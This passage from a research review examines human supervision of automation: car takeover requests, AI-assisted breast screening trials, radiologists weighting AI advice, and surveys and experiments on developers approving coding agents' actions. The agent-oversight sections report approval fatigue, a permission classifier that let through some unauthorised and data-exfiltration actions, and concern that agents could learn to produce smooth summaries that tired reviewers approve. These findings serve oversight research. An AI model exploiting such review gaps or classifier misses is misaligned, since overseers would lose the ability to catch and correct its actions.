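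The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The car must issue one for planned events, such as reaching the motorway exit on its route, and for unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. These are critical-event triggers in Inagaki's classification because they depend on the road rather than on signs of the driver's state.

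As soon as the car issues a takeover request, it must switch off whatever the driver was doing on its built-in displays, but the driver may still be holding a phone or tablet. In the meta-analysis, handheld devices delayed drivers much more than hands-free visual tasks did. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not be allowed to use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

If the driver does not resume control during the transition phase, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" by itself. It can stop, for example, on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. The car also performs this manoeuvre after a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane keeping system. The driver can override the system at any time.

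Some hazards leave no time to ask the driver to take over. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 130 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead, a driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to react would travel 98 metres before responding. The car therefore has to make an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

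At the original limit of 60 km/h, the same driver would travel 45 metres before reacting, and the car would need another 28 metres to stop. The higher limit makes the system more useful but leaves more of the response to the automation.

Designers of AI agents could apply the same principle by having the agent work out how to stop safely before it asks for help. This is often easier for an agent than for a car, because a coding agent can leave the files as they are and wait, while a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight and is waiting for permission to buy the new one is more like the car, because the customer has no flight while it waits.

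### The Tempe crash

In 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle under human supervision hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020) compare this crash with one involving a Tesla Model 3. In both, the driver was not paying proper attention. Tesla's Autopilot system requires drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel, but the car's sensors showed that this driver had not. DiMatteo and colleagues regard the crashes as evidence that people tend to withdraw their attention when they supervise automation, as pilots had done many years earlier.

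The Tempe crash shows that assigning a person to watch the automation does not guarantee that they will watch it, which is a counterexample to any safety argument that relies on constant attention. But the driver's inattention does not prove that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash. That depends on when the pedestrian became visible and how quickly a driver could have reacted.

A single case is also weak evidence about how dangerous inattention is. Suppose that people supervising such vehicles look away 10% of the time. They would then be looking away in 10% of crashes if doing so had no effect on safety, and in 18% if it doubled the risk. Doubling the risk therefore makes it only 1.8 times as likely that the driver in a given crash was looking away. A well-known case is even weaker evidence, because people tend to remember and write about crashes that seem to illustrate a lesson.

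To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to know how often drivers look away without incident, which cameras in ordinary cars could record. UN Regulation 157 requires cars with conditional automation to store enough data to reconstruct their interactions with the driver. If manufacturers collected and shared these records, researchers could count the handovers that went well as well as those that ended in a crash.

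## Clinical studies of dividing image reading between AI and radiologists

Breast screening produces complete records, which studies of drivers lack. Radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from thousands of healthy women, so researchers can count every reading. Within about two years, they also learn of most of the cancers that readers missed. An AI system can score each examination before anyone looks at it, and a screening programme can use that score to decide how many people should read the images.

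In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each examination. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further tests, and a recall that reveals no cancer is a false positive. An interval cancer is a cancer that screening did not find and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which second readings added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. In a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), they tested whether an AI system could select the examinations that need a second reading.

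### The allocation rule in MASAI

The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists displayed these marks only after reading the images without them. They were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

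The trial ran at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so differences in their skill should largely cancel out.

### Cancers found, false alarms and workload

Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women as a safety check. With AI, readers found 244 cancers and made 44.3% fewer readings. Without it, they found 203 cancers, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*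 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
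| Share of women without cancer not recalled (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Readers with AI found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to read the images of the first 80,033 women.

The trial mainly aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. It narrowly did so. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was just below 1.20. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, reports that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

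The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it would have occurred even if interval cancers had not fallen, bringing sensitivity to 78.4%. Readers with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Doctors therefore diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, so unless chance produced the gap, many of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found later or not at all.

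Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have caused harm. However, 53 of them were invasive, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to stay harmless, than the comparison group. The next screening rounds should show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

### Where the readings were useful

The safety report breaks down the AI group's results by risk score, leaving out 306 examinations that the system failed to score.

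| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Recalls | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

The AI assigned two readers to only 7% of examinations, and these contained 85% of the cancers that readers found. Among examinations scored 1 to 7, a radiologist reading 50 an hour would need about 100 hours to find one cancer. Reading these examinations also produced 253 false positives, 41% of the group's total. A programme might still decide that finding one cancer justifies 100 hours of reading, but it should first consider whether the radiologist could find more cancers by spending that time on other work.

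The radiologists clearly contributed when scores were high. They recalled 189 of the 490 women with the highest 1% of scores, and 136 of those had cancer. If the system had automatically recalled the other 301, the group's 617 false positives could have increased by as many as 301.

MASAI compared two procedures as wholes, so it cannot show which part of the new one increased cancer detection. The AI group had fewer second readings, but its radiologists also had risk scores, marks on the images and an instruction about the highest scores. Removing second readings is unlikely to have helped find cancer. The trial is good evidence that a programme can drop most second readings if it also gives its radiologists the AI's information, but it does not establish that the allocation rule would be safe without that information. The evidence is also limited to one reading centre, where most radiologists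 were experienced, and one make of X-ray machine.

### PRAIM and the choice of cases

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. Two radiologists still read every examination. Radiologists who used the AI viewer saw a "normal" tag on the examinations that the AI rated least suspicious, about 57% of the total. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

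After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it (6.7 versus 5.7 per 1,000 women) and recalled 2.5% fewer women (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000). Without the adjustment, they found 7.7% more cancers with AI and recalled 16% more women. The adjustment has a large effect because radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used the viewer to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which moved cancers into the control group.

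Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. This cannot correct for radiologists choosing which software to use for other reasons, such as noticing a suspicious area before switching. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found a spurious difference of only 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. PRAIM therefore supports MASAI's finding in a wider range of clinics, but is much weaker evidence of the size of the benefit.

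The safety net issued 2,233 alerts when the AI disagreed with a radiologist. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only follow-up can show how often they were right to do so.

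### Deferral tested on past cases

In both studies, at least one person read every examination. CoDoC, a deferral system from Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), would let the AI decide some cases alone. It uses the AI's scores and clinicians' decisions on past cases with known outcomes to learn the ranges of scores in which the AI is more reliable than the clinician. For a new case, it accepts the AI's answer if the score falls within those ranges and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading for the same number of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians.

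A test on past cases can use thousands of them without risk to patients, but it assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a problem with this assumption in a different system, made by Google. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. When the researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, the inputs differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold. A deferral rule with fixed score ranges would probably have assigned some cases to the AI that should have gone to radiologists, or the reverse.

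Running the AI silently on new cases can detect such a shift, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to deferral, because they work as before. CoDoC's test has the same limitation, because its records come from clinicians who read the full mix of cases. A radiologist given mainly doubtful images might read more carefully than the records suggest, or recall too many women.

### Why radiologists did not benefit from AI advice

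Most AI tools in use only show their predictions and leave every decision to the radiologist. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this arrangement with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists.

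The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although they moved their own probability estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, made the radiologists more accurate, so they had useful information to add.

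Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. In their model, underweighting the prediction only reduces its benefit, while treating it as independent can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

For example, suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on one patient's image raises the odds of pneumonia to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the AI has responded only to the same shadow, its agreement adds no information. A radiologist who treats that agreement as new evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. One who gives the AI half its weight multiplies them by 2, the square root of 4, to 8 to 1, or 89%. If treatment is justified only above 85%, both radiologists will treat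 a patient whom they would rightly have left untreated without the AI's advice.

These errors explain why assigning a case to either the AI or a radiologist often works better than giving the radiologist the AI's advice. When the AI is confident, a radiologist who gives its prediction too little weight makes a good prediction worse. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist may do better without seeing its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI advice. Like CoDoC's test, the calculation assumes that radiologists would be just as accurate if they received only selected cases.

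*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which includes a re-analysis of the radiologists' data, also finds that people give AI advice too little weight. In a study of people who checked factual claims online, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that they underweighted the AI mainly because they overestimated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. Teaching people how accurate the AI is would then leave most of the problem uncorrected.

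The fact-checkers also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide those cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. The method predicts how well a policy will work without assuming how people reach their decisions, and it was accurate for policies that were not in the data used to make the predictions. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, a plan by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), had registered in advance the policies to be tested on 2,000 participants in the second round. But checking a claim online is very different from reading an X-ray, and a fact-checking mistake has no consequences for a patient.

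Another way to avoid double-counting is to collect the two opinions separately and combine them with a rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had suspected anything. Eisemann and colleagues report that, in the same study, the AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

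### Combinations of people and AI in other tasks

The result for AI advice also appears outside radiology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were typical in decision tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better.

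The meta-analysis sets a demanding standard by comparing the human-AI combination with the better of the two working alone. If a radiologist is right 80% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 86%, the combination counts as a loss even though the radiologist has improved by six percentage points. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so its success is compatible with the meta-analysis. Nobody knows how well the AI alone would have read the same women's mammograms.

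The average also comes mostly from experiments on advice rather than division of labour. Big Medium, a design studio, points out in an article with the same title that only three of the more than 100 experiments split the task between person and machine according to their strengths. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that adding a person to an AI's decision, or an AI to a person's, will improve it, but it provides little evidence about a rule like MASAI's.

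Later syntheses have also moved away from a single verdict. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes fitting the AI's role to the task instead of asking how people can adapt to the AI, with the type of task and the relative ability of human and AI as the deciding factors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes detection in images from open-ended diagnosis. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials.

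MASAI's radiologists may have used AI better than those who read chest X-rays because they read each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks. They also learned over many months which of their recalls had been cancer. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback increased the readers' trust and skill. They base this on the gain in detection, which grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the second, although that growth could be due to chance.

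### Readers' attention when easy cases are removed

An allocation rule changes how often a radiologist can expect to find cancer. At MASAI's safety check, radiologists in the control group found cancer in about one examination in 197. In the AI group, they found it in one in 14 examinations with a risk score of 10 and about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. According to SEEV, people pay less attention when they expect to find little, and the fact-checkers did make less effort when the AI was confident.

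Lång and colleagues hoped to use this effect. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a woman's risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. The overall false-positive rate stayed the same, but it may have fallen in one risk group and risen in the other. Allegretto's article *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* misstates the interval-cancer result in its title, but it reports Lång's statement that her team is running the AI on the control group's images. The team can then compare readers who saw a score with readers who did not, for examinations of equal risk.

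That comparison may answer the question about false positives, but cancers are so rare among exams with low scores that it could fail to detect a serious lapse in readers' attention. If seeing a low score made readers overlook half the cancers they would otherwise have found, a trial would need to be about three times the size of MASAI to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

PRAIM comes closest to measuring attention, because its software recorded reading times. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag, and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. But the software recorded times only in the AI viewer, so the times don't show whether the normal tag made radiologists hurry or whether clear images are quicker to read anyway. Reading normal-tagged examinations faster could also be a sensible use of time.

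Radiologists in PRAIM may have missed some cancers in examinations that the AI rated normal. Among these examinations, readers found 20 cancers in 154,891 with the AI viewer and 25 in 107,164 without it, a rate about 45% lower with AI. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance, and it could also have arisen because radiologists switched to their usual software when an image rated normal looked suspicious. The published MASAI and PRAIM results include no eye tracking, which could at least show whether readers search low-risk images less thoroughly.

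Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would be 15% lower. In the AI group, cancers would make up one in 64 of the remaining examinations instead of one in 155. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they do now, which a trial would need to test.

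Radiologists' behaviour can also change over the years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The radiologists learned to reject roughly the right number if about 10% of the AI's positive findings are wrong, but became complacent if 30% are. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to show which happened. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none.

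## Usage records and surveys of people supervising AI agents

The radiologists who rejected fewer AI findings over time may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking, and it was impossible to tell which from the hospital system's records. Companies that sell AI agents have the same problem, even with far more data. They record millions of approvals and interruptions, but rarely whether an approved action caused harm.

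### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic, an American AI company, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. By default, users have to approve the agent's actions, but they can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

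Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in users' strategy. New users who approve each action can refuse a bad one beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Most turns may need no correction, so this figure alone doesn't show neglect.

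The agent also stops of its own accord. On complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort the reasons for both kinds of stop, and the most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
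| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

In 48% of its stops, the agent offered a choice or clarified a request, and users can usually answer such questions well. It asked for approval in only 11%, and those requests are harder to judge. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

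### Why these records cannot show under-attending

How much attention is too little depends on how often the agent fails and how serious its failures are, and Anthropic's records include neither. They also don't show how often users looked, because a user who watches a turn closely and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching.

Suppose one user watches every turn and interrupts the 9% that go wrong. A second user does harder work, in which 30% of turns go wrong, but watches only 30% of them. This user also interrupts 9% of turns, but misses errors in another 21%.

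Comparing new and experienced users is also difficult because they are partly different people. Only those who liked the agent enough to keep using it reach 750 sessions, and they may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they disliked.

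In records from Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If the agent made fewer mistakes, its users had less reason to intervene. The intervention rate can therefore fall when supervision is good and rise when it is poor.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents built by its customers. Its model classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. If that figure is right, an operator who approved every action would answer 125 requests for each irreversible one. This favours requesting approval only for selected actions, although reversible errors can still do harm until someone finds them. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because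 the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Automatic approval

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission requests. Careful users could produce this rate, so it doesn't prove that people approve without reading. In the earlier example, 2% of actions were wrong and the operator refused 5% of sound ones. An operator who caught 90% of the errors would accept 93.3% of requests, and one who caught 30% would accept 94.5%. Because so few actions are wrong, the acceptance rate hardly depends on how many errors the operator catches.

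In auto mode, fixed rules allow most actions, such as reading a file. A classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous) decides the remaining cases in place of the user. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Let through 17% |
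| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Let through 5.7% |

The 17% error rate matters most, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers the classifier much safer than no checks, but not a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. Anthropic reports no comparable error rate for users, so it is unknown whether the classifier catches more dangerous actions than a typical user does.

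If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and returns the decision to the user. This trigger depends on the agent's behaviour and does not require measuring the operator. It should seldom fire by mistake. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, with independent errors, 20 false refusals would take 5,000 checked actions on average. But the user may not have followed the work, and Endsley and Kiris's participants made slow decisions in that position.

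### What makes developers look closely

Researchers can use surveys to ask about checking that usage records miss. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default.

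Of the respondents, 77% check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. A third have become less careful over time. Interviewees also mentioned deadlines, and one described shipping code after testing it but without reading it, because it was due in three hours. Apart from the deadlines, the answers fit the SEEV model quite well, since people look more when missing a problem would have serious consequences and less at familiar requests that have never caused trouble.

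Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A system that learns from a user's past decisions might stop asking after 50 quick approvals, even if the user approved quickly only because they were tired or running late. A deferral rule has to learn from cases with known outcomes, and an approval doesn't show how the action turned out.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and compared how they review an agent's code with how they review its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thorough code review is therefore a poor predictor of how someone handles permission requests, which matters because a command can delete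 data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Some other results are less comfortable still:

- Developers who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review, and they did not make up for it with more safeguards.
- Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of the rest. Adjusting for how much they used agents did not remove the difference.
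- Those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

Approving a harmless action without a close look can be sensible, so these findings don't prove that people pay too little attention. That reasoning is weak for the 21% who often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files this way, because a leak can't be undone. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code approved such access without reading the request less often. The comparison may give them something definite to check, or they may be more careful people.

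Wu and colleagues also asked developers when agents should stop, and 65% wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, while 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Both triggers depend on the task and require no information about where the developer is looking. A single setting for everyone would still work poorly, because differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities explained only 2%.

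Both surveys relied on volunteers' descriptions of themselves, which are probably too favorable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agent did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial or no understanding.

### Short cuts in reviewing an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work jointly with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. They reviewed changes to large existing systems most strictly, sometimes more strictly than a colleague's work, and gave agents a freer hand with prototypes. When reviewing finished work, they used four short cuts:

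1. They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
3. They skimmed the changes and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
4. They trusted the agent when the programming language or the subject was new to them.

Reading test results is much quicker than reading code, but it is only as reliable as the tests. This is a limitation when the agent also writes the tests, because it may misunderstand the task in the same way when writing both. One developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence if something could lead both agents to make the same mistake, and the same applies when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray.

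In the fourth short cut, developers skip checking where they know least. A developer who cannot read the language would catch few errors even with more effort, so the remedy is to give the review to someone who can read it.

These developers rarely watched agents at work, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account of experienced users who monitor agents and step in. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers gave agents such small tasks that there was little to watch. A year later, 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, but 40% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some respondents evidently did both, depending on the task.

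### One person and several agents

Supervising several agents is harder than supervising one. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of how people use its own agent, Codex, found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours also rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

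Queueing theory, which Senders wanted to apply to pilots, shows how fast an operator's load can build up. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes on average before it needs an answer, each answer takes the operator 3 minutes on average, and both times vary at random.

| Agents | Share of operator's time spent answering | Average wait before the operator turns to a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | None |
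| 3 | 62% | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 | 86% | 4.4 minutes |

The Pairwise Coordination Policy described earlier could help decide which question to answer first. But an operator who spends 86% of the time answering questions has little time left for agents that have gone wrong without asking anything. The Codex figures measure how many agents run at once, not how many questions they ask, so they do not show how many users are near that workload.

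Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A novice's instruction led to about 5 actions, and an expert's to about 12. Experts therefore have more to check per instruction, although they presumably know better where to look.

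### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the user has to complete a task while judging plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read them. After many routine approvals, the user stops paying close attention, a condition known as approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have maintained the user's skill and understanding of the project. Bainbridge described the same loss among plant operators, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

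Much of the evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from people's accounts of their own boredom. The feedback loop is possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in a deployed agent. One reply to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This explains why supervising agents is harder, but not why people could not get better at it.

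Another interpretation is that users do get better at supervising agents with experience. They stop approving each step because most steps don't need it, and save their attention for those that do. Anthropic favours this view and opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, which would also make its product slower. Its study of expertise gives the view some support. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, verification relied on signs such as passing tests, saved code and the user's own confirmation, so a session would count as a success even if the developer accepted faulty code because it passed its tests.

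Wu and colleagues' survey is evidence against the rival interpretation, because we might expect users who had deliberately changed strategy to add safeguards as they dropped approvals. But the survey did not measure how well users noticed problems while an agent was running.

### Data that could separate the two readings

Under both readings, experienced users would spend less time on the average request, so averages cannot be used to distinguish them. Suppose 10% of requests are risky. A user who spends 30 seconds on each risky request and 5 on each of the others averages 7.5 seconds, the same as a user who spends 7.5 seconds on every request. Distinguishing the two readings would require records that separate requests by risk and follow the same people over months.

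| Measurement | If supervision wears people down | If people become selective |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on risky requests | Falls, as it does for harmless ones | Holds steady or rises |
| Serious planted errors caught | Fewer over time | As many or more |
| Time from an error to the interruption | Grows | Stays short |
| Effect of a break | Checking recovers | Little change |

Mitchell and colleagues propose several such measures, including review times and planted errors. Planted errors are the most informative because their number and difficulty are known, whereas a fall in refusals could mean that the agent had improved. Experiments with seeded defects use the same method under controlled conditions. Comparing performance before and after a break can distinguish fatigue from a change of strategy, but it would not reveal lost skill, which rest does not restore. To measure lost skill,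 an employer would have to watch people do the work without the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use these data to judge staff, and that people may change how they work to improve their recorded results. An operator who knows that the system records review time can leave a request open while reading email.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse what it does. This duty would not normally cover a coding agent that repairs an online shop, because that is not a high-risk use under the Act.

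The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The article does not specify how often an overseer must check, for how long, or what share of errors they must catch. A fixed number would suit few systems, because systems differ in how often they fail and how serious the failures are. But without any measure of attention, a company can show that its overseer had a working stop button and the authority to use it, yet have no evidence that the overseer would have noticed when to use it.

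## Controlled experiments on people supervising AI agents

When researchers plant the errors in an experiment, they know which ones people miss, information that usage records lack. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in an AI coding agent's work. They also recorded participants' typing, eye movements, heart rate and breathing, so their data can be used to test several possible triggers.

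### Defects that passed the tests

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' charges and refunds. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect that passed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

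Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants seldom failed because they had not checked at all. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the supplied checks.

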